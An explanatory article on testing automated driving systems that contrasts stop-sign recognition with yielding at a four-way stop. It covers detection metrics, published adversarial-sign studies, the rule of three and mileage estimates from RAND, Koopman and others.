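# Why yielding in rare, complex traffic is harder to test than recognising a stop sign

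## What a car must do at a stop sign and when it must yield

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole task of driving a vehicle, without a human driver, within stated conditions. Some companies already use these systems to carry passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Engineers have to find out whether the system drives well enough, both before it carries anyone and for as long as it stays on the road. Recognising a stop sign is one of the easier parts of driving to test because the sign has a standard shape and colour, photographs of it are plentiful, and people mostly agree on whether a photograph contains one. Taking turns with other people at a busy junction is much harder to test because the cases are rarer and more varied, the people in them react to the car, and observers may disagree about who should have gone first.

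### The driving system

Much of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Its definition of the driving task covers steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable through lights, horn, signals and gestures. A driver who flashes the headlights to let someone through is therefore doing part of the driving task, and a system that replaces the driver takes on that part too.

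At Levels 1 and 2, the automation is a driver support feature that handles steering, speed or both while a human driver supervises it and does the rest. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is in this group despite its name; Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* describes it as a driver-assistance system that Tesla is trying to turn into full autonomy. SAE International reserves the term ADS for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3 a person must stay ready to take over on request, while at Levels 4 and 5 the system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Driverless operation means that nobody in the vehicle is driving or standing by to drive, though there may be passengers. When the car meets a situation it cannot manage, a person elsewhere may provide remote assistance by sending it information or advice, but does not steer it.

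The difference matters for testing because a supervising driver corrects mistakes before they play out. If the car starts to go out of turn and the driver brakes, nobody learns what the car would have done next. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, writes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that driving with no human in the car reveals situations that human supervisors or simulations might "unconsciously smooth over". Waymo has an interest in saying so, since it has driverless experience that most rivals lack, but the point about supervised driving still holds.

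Nearly every ADS also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions its developers designed it for. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A developer can use the operational design domain to exclude snow, motorways or a difficult district, but it is much less useful for excluding difficult human behaviour. If a company operates in a city with four-way stops, its cars will encounter drivers who go out of turn and drivers who wave others through.

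Engineers have usually divided the work of an ADS into stages. In a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2025, a Waymo researcher named Hwang described three stages: perception, which works out the current state of the world; prediction, which forecasts future states; and planning, which chooses turns, acceleration and steering. The alternative is an end-to-end model, a single learned system that turns sensor data into a driving path or steering commands without stages that can be checked separately. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building such systems.

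Someone has to judge whether the car's path was right whatever the system's design, but a tester can inspect more in a system with stages. If the car pulls out in front of a cyclist, an engineer can check whether perception missed the cyclist, prediction had the cyclist stopping, or planning accepted too small a gap. A pure end-to-end model outputs only the path. This is one reason Waymo objects to such models, and its own design combines features of both. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that engineers can train end to end but that still produces explicit objects and road layout along the way. A separate layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it. The two camps may differ less than their marketing implies. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points to EMMA, a Waymo research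 model that goes directly from camera data to driving paths, objects and road layout.

### A four-way stop

In this example, an automated car approaches a California junction from the south, intending to go straight on. Every approach has a stop sign. A red car faces it from the north, signalling a left turn across its path. A grey car comes from the east, on the automated car's right, and a cyclist from the west, on its left. A pedestrian stands at the north-east corner, beside the crosswalk that the automated car would cross as it leaves the junction.

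The red car stops first. The automated car and the grey car stop next, at almost the same moment. The cyclist arrives last and slows but doesn't fully stop. The driver of the red car then waves a hand instead of going, and the grey car begins to creep forward.

Under the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook*, everyone stops, the first to arrive goes first, and if two road users arrive together, the one on the right goes first. Pedestrians have the right of way throughout. The red car therefore goes first, followed by the grey car, the automated car and the cyclist, while the pedestrian can cross at any point. But an automated driving system (ADS) can apply the rule only once it has established that it has a stop sign, that the others have one too, who arrived when, who is waving whom through, and who is about to move.

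A single camera image can normally show the car's own stop sign, but whether the other approaches also have signs is less obvious, because the same red octagon is used at junctions where the cross street does not stop. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes two cases in which the autonomous car makes the same one-second stop at a stop sign while another car approaches on a crossing road that has none. In the first case, the other car is already in the junction when the stop ends, so the autonomous car should wait. In the second, the other car is still far away, so the autonomous car should go.

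In the United States, a small plaque can show that every approach to a junction has to stop. According to FHWA's *STOP Signs* (2009), a brief from the Federal Highway Administration, an "ALL WAY" plaque must hang below the stop sign at such junctions, and the plaque remains in the national sign manual, FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023). One good image of the car's own sign may therefore be enough, provided that the plaque is present and legible. Otherwise the system has to work out whether everyone must stop from a map or from the signs on the other approaches. *Interaction Dataset of Autonomous Vehicles with Traffic Lights and Signs* (2025) describes a method that takes the positions of four nearby stop signs and computes cross products, which are positive or negative depending on the direction of turn from one line to the next. If all four are positive or all four are negative, the stop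 signs form the corners of a convex four-sided figure, and the method classes the place as a four-way stop. It ignores clusters of fewer than four signs, so it would miss a three-armed junction where everyone must stop.

A single image of three cars waiting at their stop lines doesn't show the order in which they arrived, so the system must have tracked each car since before it stopped, including any that a parked lorry hid for a while. *Decision Making in Urban Traffic* (2025), which models a similar four-way stop, gives the highest right of way to a pedestrian on the crosswalk and the lowest to a car farther from its stop line than the car whose movements are being planned. Distance to the line can stand in for order of arrival while the cars are still approaching, but not once they have all stopped.

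The rules also differ on which event decides who goes first. California's handbook gives the turn to the vehicle that arrives first, while Manitoba Public Insurance's *Driver's Handbook*, from Canada, gives it to the vehicle that stops first. If the grey car reached its line just before the automated car reached its own, but stopped after it, the two handbooks would put the cars in opposite orders. The tie rule in California's *Vehicle Code section 21800* uses a third event and applies when two vehicles enter the junction at the same time. Human drivers rarely notice these differences, but anyone programming the rule or marking a test result has to account for them.

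The wave is even harder to interpret. An image can show the red car's driver raising a hand, but the driver may be waving on the automated car, the grey car, or the pedestrian, who would cross in front of both the automated car and the red one. The direction of the driver's gaze helps show who is meant, as does the way the others respond over the next second or two.

Even people cannot always tell whether a creeping car is about to cross. Manitoba Public Insurance advises drivers to roll slowly forward to show that they intend to proceed, so a few inches of movement may be a signal or the start of the crossing. An automated car needs several images to measure the movement, and interpreting it requires predicting what the other driver will do. That prediction depends on what the automated car does, since the driver of the grey car may stop if the automated car edges forward too.

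A car that waits until everything is clear may get stuck, because the others may be waiting too. *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019) calls this deadlock and proposes to avoid it by having vehicles exchange their positions, speeds and intentions. The cyclist, the pedestrian and the two human drivers at this corner do not exchange this information. An automated car that stays at the line when it should have gone also makes an error, known as unnecessary yielding. The order is not absolute, though, because the handbook tells drivers never to assume that others will give way, and to give up their own turn when that helps prevent a collision.

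### Yielding situations, encounters and the long tail

In a yielding situation, two or more road users want the same space, and a rule, a signal or negotiation has to settle the order in which they go. This is close to what traffic researchers call an interaction. *Defining interactions* (Markkula et al., 2020) proposed a definition that others have adopted, in which at least two road users behave as if they may both be about to occupy the same place at the same time. *InterHub* (2024), a dataset of recorded driving, splits this into the number of road users, the conflict over space and time, and their influence on one another. A working traffic light largely removes that influence. The review *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) observes that two drivers on different arms of a signalled junction do not usually affect each other, because one has green and the other has red.

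An encounter is one meeting of the car with a given kind of situation. The whole episode at the four-way stop is a single encounter, even if the cameras took several hundred pictures of it. Traffic-safety researchers often use the word more narrowly. Kaths (2022), in *Cyclists interactions with other road users from a safety perspective*, describes Christer Hydén's pyramid, in which "encounters" are the frequent, harmless meetings at the base, with conflicts above them and crashes at the top. Here, conflicts and crashes also count as encounters, because the aim is to count how often a car faces a situation.

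The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but that cars collectively encounter regularly. Four-way stops have a long tail too. When a traffic light fails in California, drivers must treat the junction as if it had stop signs in all directions, so the car has to handle a four-way stop with no stop sign to detect. After a collision, a police officer may be directing traffic by hand. Waymo handles this case with a vision-language model, a learned model that processes images and text together.

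### The parts of a test

Testing whether a car recognises a stop sign takes the same steps as testing whether it yields correctly. A tester chooses a sample of cases, supplies a correct answer for each, runs the system on them, scores the results, and uses the score to predict how the system will drive.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives a notation for the middle of this process. In it, *q* is the state of the tested car, such as its position and speed, and *s* is the state of the other moving objects. A test case (*q*₀, *s*₀, …, *s*ₙ) fixes where the tested car starts and everything the other objects do. The car responds with its own sequence of states, *q*₀, …, *q*ₙ, and the two sequences together form a scenario. A test oracle, which can be a rule or a person, then gives a verdict of pass or fail on each property under test, such as avoiding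 collisions or obeying traffic rules.

A sign-recognition test needs little more than an image and a label. At the four-way stop, the tester has fixed *s*₀ to *s*ₙ in advance, but the grey car's next move should depend on what the automated car does. Li and colleagues accept fixed movements for other road users when the tested car has the lower priority, since the others then need not adjust to it. When priority can shift during the scenario, they think designing suitable behaviour for the others is as complex as designing a safe driving system.

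A test can also give the wrong result. Li and colleagues call it false rejection when a car fails a case that no car with its brakes and acceleration could handle, such as when a tester scripts the grey car to pull out at the last moment. False acceptance happens when the pass mark is too loose. If a car only has to avoid a collision at the four-way stop, one that waits until the junction is empty passes every time, and the tester learns almost nothing about whether it can take its turn.

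Engineers can trace a test of a conventional system to a written requirement, but Koopman and Wagner (2016) pointed out in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that a learned system's training data serve as its requirements. Those data may omit a moderately rare case. People can't reliably predict how the model will handle such a case, because it may respond quite differently to two cases that look almost the same to them. Success in a test with a cyclist who stops at the line is therefore weak evidence of how the car will respond on the road to a cyclist who only slows down.

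| Part of the test | Recognising a stop sign | Yielding at a four-way stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of cases | Images of signs, easy to collect in quantity | Whole encounters that differ in people, timing and layout, many of them rare |
| Correct answer | A label on which people mostly agree | An order that depends on arrival, gestures and local rules, sometimes with more than one acceptable answer |
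| Way to run the case | Give the system a recorded image | Let the car act for several seconds among people, or models of people, who respond |
| Score | Signs missed and false alarms | Failures to yield and unnecessary yielding |
| Inference to future driving | From many images to similar signs | From fewer encounters to others that may differ in ways that matter |

Yielding and sign recognition differ only in degree in how hard they are to test. Detecting the sign is the first step in yielding, and a car that misses its own stop sign may never work out whose turn it is. Sign recognition also has awkward cases, such as a sign behind a branch or a school bus's folding stop sign, which applies only while it is extended. Some yielding situations are nearly as easy to mark as a photograph. When there is one crossing car in plain view and priority is clear, a tester can write down "wait" or "go"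 before the run begins.

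## How stop-sign recognition is tested

A test of stop-sign recognition starts with images from real roads. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, described in *Man vs. Computer*, is a public test on which research teams competed in 2011. To build it, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues drove around Germany in daylight, recorded about ten hours of video at 25 frames per second, and labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs by hand. They then dropped every sign that appeared in fewer than 30 images and every type of sign with fewer than nine examples, and kept 30 evenly spaced images of each remaining sign. This left 51,840 images covering 43 of the 70 types of sign in the original recordings, so the benchmark excluded the rarest types.

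The images then have to be divided into a training set and a test set. Stallkamp and colleagues put all the images of any one physical sign in the same set. Otherwise a system could train on a sign and score well by recognising the same sign from a metre further down the road.

In the German benchmark, the signs are already cropped out of the street scene, so the system only has to name them, whereas a detector in a car must also find them. To test a detector, a labeller draws a box around each sign in the full camera image and names its type. The detector then draws and names its own boxes. *Contrastive Learning-Driven Traffic Sign Perception* (2025) uses a common scoring rule, which divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If the result is at least 0.5 and the type is right, the detector's box counts as a hit. A box with less overlap is a false alarm, as is a second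 box on the same sign. A labelled sign that the detector doesn't find is a miss.

Suppose that a set of images contains 1,000 labelled stop signs, and that a detector finds 950 of them, misses 50 and raises 20 false alarms. Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of the real signs that it finds:

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms) = 950 / (950 + 20) ≈ 97.9%

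recall = hits / (hits + misses) = 950 / (950 + 50) = 95%

A tester needs both precision and recall because engineers can often raise one by letting the other fall. A detector set to report anything faintly red will miss very few signs but raise many false alarms, and the car will brake for no reason. If engineers set it to report only the clearest signs, nearly every report will be right, but the car will drive past signs it should have obeyed. Precision also depends on how many images without stop signs are in the test. If the tester adds thousands of them and the same detector raises 80 more false alarms, precision falls to 90.5% while recall stays at 95%.

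### Frames and encounters

These counts treat each image, or frame, as a separate case, but a car approaching a stop sign films it many times. Suppose two detectors are each tested on ten stop signs, with 30 frames of each sign. One misses three frames of every sign, while the other misses only the 30 frames of a single sign. Both have a recall of 90% per frame. Counted per encounter, the first detector found all ten signs and the second found nine, so only the second would have let the car drive through a junction with the stop sign undetected.

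An encounter score must also account for timing. A car travelling at 25 miles per hour and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop. If the detector first finds the sign at 10 metres, the car would have to brake much harder to stop at the line, but a tester who checks only whether the sign was ever detected will record a success.

How the car uses a detection also matters. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the sign-reading systems in four cars on sale in the United States. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars had kept the sign in memory. A car with this kind of memory misses a sign only if it fails to detect it at every point on the approach.

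Storing detected signs in memory makes misses rarer but false alarms more common. Wang and colleagues model this by dividing the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the system to detect and store a sign. If the chance of a miss in each stretch is *x*, the chance of missing the sign altogether is *x*ᵐ. If the chance of a false alarm in each stretch is *x*, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ. With *x* at 50% and five stretches, the car misses the sign on about 3% of approaches but stores a false one on about 97%.

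The formula assumes that a miss in one stretch doesn't make a miss in the next more likely, which is often untrue. By this calculation, a detector that misses 5% of stretches would miss fewer than one sign in three million. But a branch that hides a sign in one frame usually hides it in the next, and low sun can make a sign hard to detect throughout the approach. More than 15% of the errors made by the best system in the 2011 competition came from one physical sign, which was so overexposed in about half of its images that its yellow centre had nearly vanished. Testers therefore have to measure the score per encounter directly, which leaves them with far fewer cases. The German test set has 12,630 images but only 421 signs, with 30 images of each.

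Counting frames can also skew a test towards particular signs. Cars pass stop signs slowly, so their cameras take many nearly identical images of each one. Before Stallkamp and colleagues limited each sign to 30 images, the number per sign ranged from about five to 250.

### Scores from 2011 to 2026

The German benchmark is best known for comparing people with machines. Stallkamp and colleagues divided the test images among 32 people, who named 98.84% of them correctly on average. The best of eight candidates then worked through the whole test set and named 99.22% correctly. The winning system, which combined the answers of several neural networks, reached 99.46%. The Institut für Neuroinformatik, which hosts the benchmark, lists a later system at 99.71%.

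The people in the test saw small, often blurred crops, without the surrounding street or the clearer view a driver gets a second later, so the result does not show that machines had become better than drivers at reading signs. More than 70% of the best person's errors were on speed-limit signs, where a single unreadable digit changes the answer. On signs with a distinctive shape, that person made no errors, while the winning system scored 99.22%.

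Recent scores are often lower because the tests are harder. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 1.2 million images of 454 types of sign from around the world, some of which they made by altering others. The best model in their main comparison was CLIP, which learns to match images with text. It correctly named 95.3% of the test images, 92.9% of those from the rarest types, and 93.1% of crops smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. Zhao and colleagues also trained the models without the German benchmark or any other images from its region, then tested them on German signs. The best model scored 95.0%, several points below the 2011 winner, which had trained on German signs and had only 43 types to choose from.

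These scores are for cropped images. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a system that also has to find the signs. The system combines a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and picks up the reflective coating on signs. At 200 metres a sign may fill only 10 by 10 pixels of the camera image, so the camera alone provides very little detail. Across 221,068 recorded sequences from more than 60 countries, the system missed 0.49% of the signs that people had labelled, or about one in 200. The result is strong, but it comes from engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, using the company's private data. The miss rate is also 100% minus recall, so it doesn't count false alarms.

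Systems do much worse on signs they weren't trained on. *SignRAG* (2025) describes a system that looks up candidates in a reference collection of signs and then chooses among them. It chose correctly for about 82% of 181 real American regulatory signs, although the right sign was among its first five candidates for 96%. Developers can usually avoid this problem with ordinary stop signs because they have plenty of images to train on, but they have more trouble with unusual ones.

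### Unusual stop signs

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, described many unusual stop signs in talks in 2020. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, a short account of one talk, mentions signs waved by road workers, hung from school buses, or mounted on a post with other signs. The team had particular trouble with signs partly hidden by leaves. Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision software, quotes Karpathy as saying in another talk that year that a product in customers' hands "cannot do just 95 percent" of cases.

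Some of these signs are hard to see, while others are easy to see but do not have the usual meaning. A plate below the octagon may exempt drivers turning right. A sign on a swinging gate applies only when the gate is across the road, and a worker's sign only while the worker is showing it to traffic. In a talk on rare driving situations (transcribed by Transcript.lol), the speaker plays a video of a cyclist riding with a stop sign that the car does not need to obey.

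Driver-assistance systems can also mistake pictures of signs for real ones. Schneier's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* cites a report that researchers at Ben-Gurion University made such systems react to a road sign that appeared for only a few frames in a billboard's video. A system that retains a sign after one brief detection may be especially prone to this error.

The tester therefore needs two labels, one for whether the image contains a stop sign and another for whether the sign applies to the car. With only the first label, detecting the cyclist's sign counts as correct, even if it makes the car brake in the middle of the road. Lazar and colleagues' system makes a similar distinction. It estimates how much of each sign is hidden, how readable it is, and whether it is relevant to the road.

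Most image collections contain few examples of unusual signs. In the training data for *Contrastive Learning-Driven Traffic Sign Perception*, 69 of the 144 sign types have fewer than ten examples each. Because these types make up so few of the images, a system can fail on nearly all of them and still get a high overall score. Testers can expose such failures by scoring each type separately, or by building a separate set of images for each known difficulty, such as signs behind leaves.

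### Altered stop signs

People can also deliberately alter a sign so that a machine misreads it. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) reports the best-known demonstration, in which stickers on a real stop sign made a neural network classify it as a different sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. This showed that a network can fail on a sign that any driver would still recognise. However, the test scored a research model frame by frame and did not involve a production car.

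Wang and colleagues, who presented their work at a security conference in 2025, tried three published methods of this kind on their four production cars. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, with one able to read both. The researchers tested two versions of each method on each car and each sign it could read, which made 30 combinations, and ran each three times. The cars read the unaltered signs correctly in every run. They also read the altered signs correctly in every run of 28 combinations. The other two combinations both involved stop signs and the same car, which failed all three runs of each.

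The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods. Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason for the difference, because an altered sign has to go unrecognised all the way along the approach. When they recalculated one method's results to allow for memory, its success rate fell from 57% of frames to about 7% of approaches. Their road tests fit this explanation less well. The one car without sign memory recognised every altered sign, and the car that failed to do so had memory, so other differences between research models and commercial systems must matter too.

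The results are reassuring about these particular methods, but less reassuring about stop signs in general. Only 12 of the 30 combinations involved a stop sign, and two of those succeeded. The researchers drove at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. They ran each combination three times, which is enough to reveal a large weakness but not an occasional one. The cars had driver-assistance systems and were not driverless.

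### Why even the hard cases are manageable

Once engineers know about a difficult kind of stop sign, they can get more examples of it. A company with many cars on the road can have them send back images that resemble the problem case. Researchers can also stage the problem case. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a test in which a human drove a real car towards a stop sign partly hidden behind a person, first at 10 and then at 25 miles per hour. The researchers recorded how confident the detector was that the sign was there.

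Engineers can also generate images by computer. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) made 105,500 images of 211 types of German sign, 500 of each, so a rare sign appears as often as a common one. They controlled the dirt, wear, lighting and shadow in each image, so a tester can change one of these while holding the others fixed to see what causes an error. However, a system may respond differently to dirt on a real sign, so the results still need checking against photographs.

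The correct answer is usually easy to determine. If a sign is distant and blurred, a labeller can identify it in a later video frame, when the car is closer, and apply that answer to all the earlier frames. Labellers make mistakes, and two of the winning system's errors in the German benchmark came from badly placed boxes, but labellers can correct these by checking the image again. Deciding whether an unusual sign applies to the car can take more thought, since the labeller may need to read a plate or know the local law, but one person who knows the rule can normally do it.

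The sign also stays where it is whatever the car does, so a tester can run new software on last year's recordings and learn whether it finds a sign that the old software missed. If the new software would have driven a slightly different path, the camera would have seen the same sign from a slightly different angle.

A good result on such a test shows only that the system found the sign, and a car can detect a stop sign and still roll through it. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested learned driving models in a simulator on pairs of routes that differed in only one respect, such as the surface pattern of a stop sign or the presence of a complete roadblock. The four strongest models were scored on a combination of driving quality and completed routes, and their scores fell most, by an average of 54%, when the car had to do something unfamiliar. One of these models received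 the exact position of every object from the simulator, so it didn't have to detect anything. Its score still fell by about 70% when the road was completely blocked and the car should have stopped and waited.

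## How much driving it takes to test a rare situation

If a car yields correctly at one four-way stop, it may be good at four-way stops, or that one may have been easy. A tester needs many encounters to tell the difference, and if the situation is rare, the car may have to drive a very long way to get them.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a car fails in a fraction *p* of its encounters with some situation, and that the encounters are independent, so a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in the next. The chance of passing one encounter is 1 − *p*, and the chance of passing *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean encounters, the tester can work out how high the failure rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of such a record:

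(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a car handles a situation *n* times without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 encounters without a failure, the bound is 1 in 100. To show that the car fails less than once in 1,000 encounters, the tester needs about 3,000 without a failure.

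The 95% means that a car with a failure rate above the bound would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that a passing car's failure rate is below the bound isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how likely that was before the test.

A car also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 2,000 encounters is twice as good as required, but has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure. One that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance.

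If the tester allows one failure, the calculation must include the chance of exactly one:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

Allowing one failure raises *np* from about 3 to 4.74, so the tester needs about 4,740 encounters. Allowing two failures raises that to about 6,300.

The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures in advance. Suppose the tester stops after 3,000 encounters if there were no failures, but continues to 4,740 if there was one. A car that fails once in 1,000 encounters then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If engineers change the software after the failure, the earlier encounters tested a different system, and strictly the count starts again from zero.

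### From encounters to miles

The number of miles needed is the number of encounters needed divided by the exposure rate, which is the number of encounters per mile. For illustration, if a car comes to a four-way stop every mile, 3,000 encounters take 3,000 miles. If it meets a police officer directing traffic by hand every 10,000 miles, the same number of encounters takes 30 million miles, or about 47 million if the test allows one failure.

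A given failure rate produces fewer failures in total when the situation is rare. A car that meets the officer every 10,000 miles and fails once in 1,000 encounters has one such failure every 10 million miles. To have as few failures at four-way stops, which it meets every mile, it could fail only once in 10 million encounters. Demonstrating either rate takes 30 million miles. A tester who cares only about the total can therefore accept a higher failure rate in rare situations, but not if a failure there is likely to kill someone, or if there are thousands of rare situations whose failures add up.

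Each situation also has variants. The officer may be facing the car or standing sideways, holding a torch or using bare hands, and signalling to one lane or to all of them. Suppose there are fifty equally common variants, and success with one is no evidence about the others. Each variant then occurs once every 500,000 miles and needs its own 3,000 clean encounters. The car can gather evidence on all fifty during the same driving, but this still takes about 1.5 billion miles. If some variants are rarer than others, the rarest determines the total.

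Running fifty tests also gives the car fifty chances to pass by luck. If it failed once in 1,000 encounters with every variant, it would have a 92% chance of passing at least one test. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 6,900 encounters with each variant without a failure, or roughly 3.5 billion miles of driving.

The tester could instead treat all fifty variants as one situation and collect 3,000 encounters without a failure, in whatever mix occurs on the road. This fairly tests average performance on that mix, but each variant would appear only about 60 times. A car that failed one encounter in 100 with a particular variant would have a 55% chance of handling all 60 without a failure.

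How well a car's success in one variant of a situation predicts its success in another depends on the driving system, and may not be obvious. Koopman (2026), in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, describes two scenes that both contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed signpost, and the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then go. In the other, a road worker is holding the pole, and the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Handling thousands of fixed signs correctly would be poor evidence that the car will wait for the worker.

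### Deaths per mile

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. They treated each mile as a trial and a death as a failure. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet of driverless cars would need to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 12.5 years with 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, which together would cover about 22 million miles a year.

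This is the minimum, because it assumes no deaths. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes much longer. A fleet whose true death rate was 20% lower would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing this with 95% confidence. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 11 billion miles, or more than 500 years of driving for the 100 cars. A fleet that was only 5% safer would need 215 billion miles.

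Testing for less serious outcomes takes less driving because they are more common. By the same method, a fleet would need to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that it matches the human injury rate, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show that it matches the human crash rate.

The calculation assumes that the chance of a death is the same in every mile and independent of other miles, but one crash can cause several deaths, so deaths are not fully independent. Kalra and Paddock also treated the human rate as exactly known, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Their benchmark covers all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, lorries and buses, so a company that runs only cars in one city would need a different one.

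*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND and others for relying on the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. That problem doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula. The 5 billion figure does use the bell curve, but a fleet that was 20% safer would have about 43 deaths over that distance, and with that many deaths the approximation is only a few per cent out.

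The assumption of a 100-car fleet is the most outdated. Waymo had reported more than 200 million driverless miles by 2026, so mileages of this size are now feasible.

Even 275 million miles without a death would not show that a car yields well. Many failures to yield end with another driver braking or a pedestrian stepping back, so a car could fail often without killing anyone. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, Koopman objects that a good overall rate can hide "risk hot-spots", places or kinds of driving where risk is concentrated. He also warns against comparing a fleet that drives in low-risk conditions with human averages that include high-risk ones.

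### Learning from rare failures

Rarity makes training harder as well as testing. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) uses the term "curse of rarity" for a problem that arises when dangerous events are very rare and a traffic scene takes a great many variables to describe. Most driving data then contain very little information about those events. The problem gets worse as the car improves, because it has fewer failures to learn from.

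To train a neural network, an algorithm runs it on a batch of examples and calculates how to adjust its internal numbers, or parameters, to improve the average result. If one example in a million shows a near miss, only about one in every 1,000 batches of 1,000 examples will include one. The other 999 batches contain only ordinary driving, so their adjustments may do little to improve the car's response to a near miss.

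Liu and Feng compare two ways of estimating the gradient. The first uses every example in the batch, while the second ignores the contribution of any example that isn't safety-critical. They assume that the contributions of ordinary examples cancel out on average, so both estimates are right on average. If safety-critical examples make up a fraction ρ of the data, the variance of the first estimate, or how much it fluctuates from batch to batch, is at least 1/ρ times the second's. For events that make up one example in a million, it is at least a million times as large.

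This result also depends on the assumption that safety-critical and ordinary examples produce adjustments of similar size on average. Liu and Feng expect this to be roughly true early in training, when the parameters are close to random. The theorem gives only the ratio between the two variances, so it doesn't show that ordinary driving produces more noise as dangerous events become rarer. Under these assumptions, learning suffers because the useful signal shrinks while the noise stays about the same. A longer draft, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), makes this point in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio.

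Training on more of the rare events requires someone to decide which events those are. According to the 2022 draft, they must include both crashes and near misses that the system handled well. Existing methods for unbalanced data usually work for ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, but in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to 1.

Liu and Feng also suggest building models that generalise better. They point out that people typically learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training, and hope that models trained on large amounts of text and images could supply some of the general knowledge that human learners already have. Such a model might need far fewer training examples of a police officer directing traffic, but it would need just as many clean encounters to pass the test, because the rule of three applies however the car learned.

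### Fixing failures one at a time

A long road test might be worthwhile even if it proves little, because developers fix the failures they find, which would make the car better by the end. Whether this works depends on how many kinds of failure there are.

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) gives the example of a car that meets one unsafe surprise every million miles. If its developers test it for a billion miles, they will see about 1,000 surprises. If there are only 100 kinds, each occurring once every 100 million miles, they will see each kind about ten times and, with luck, can fix them all.

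Now suppose that there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. In a billion miles of testing, the developers still see about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds. Fixing every kind they have seen removes only about 1% of the total, so the car then meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million. Koopman calls this the heavy-tail ceiling ("heavy tail" is another name for the long tail).

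Before the fixes, the failure rate is the same in both cases, so the developers have to look at how often the same kind of failure repeats to tell which case they face. With 100 equally common kinds, they can expect a repeat after about a dozen failures, but with 100,000 it will probably take several hundred. If almost every failure is still of a new kind after a great deal of driving, most future failures will probably be new too.

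Koopman's example assumes that all kinds of failure are equally common and that each fix removes exactly one kind. In practice, some kinds are more common and developers meet those first, so early fixes usually help more than later ones. One fix may also solve several problems. For example, training a car on one police officer's signals may improve its response to other officers. But a fix may also fail or make something else worse.

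There are reasons to expect many kinds of surprise, however. In his 2026 article, Koopman argues that ordinary things can create a surprise by combining in ways that change what the car should do. Ten features of a scene with five possible values each produce almost 10 million combinations. Most will not need special treatment, but developers can't easily tell in advance which ones will.

Liu and Feng argue that the difficulty is the rarity of dangerous events, whether or not the distribution has a long tail. This is true of measuring the failure rate, since the rule of three gives the same result for 100 kinds of failure as for 100,000. But the shape of the distribution largely determines whether fixing the failures seen so far will prevent the next one.

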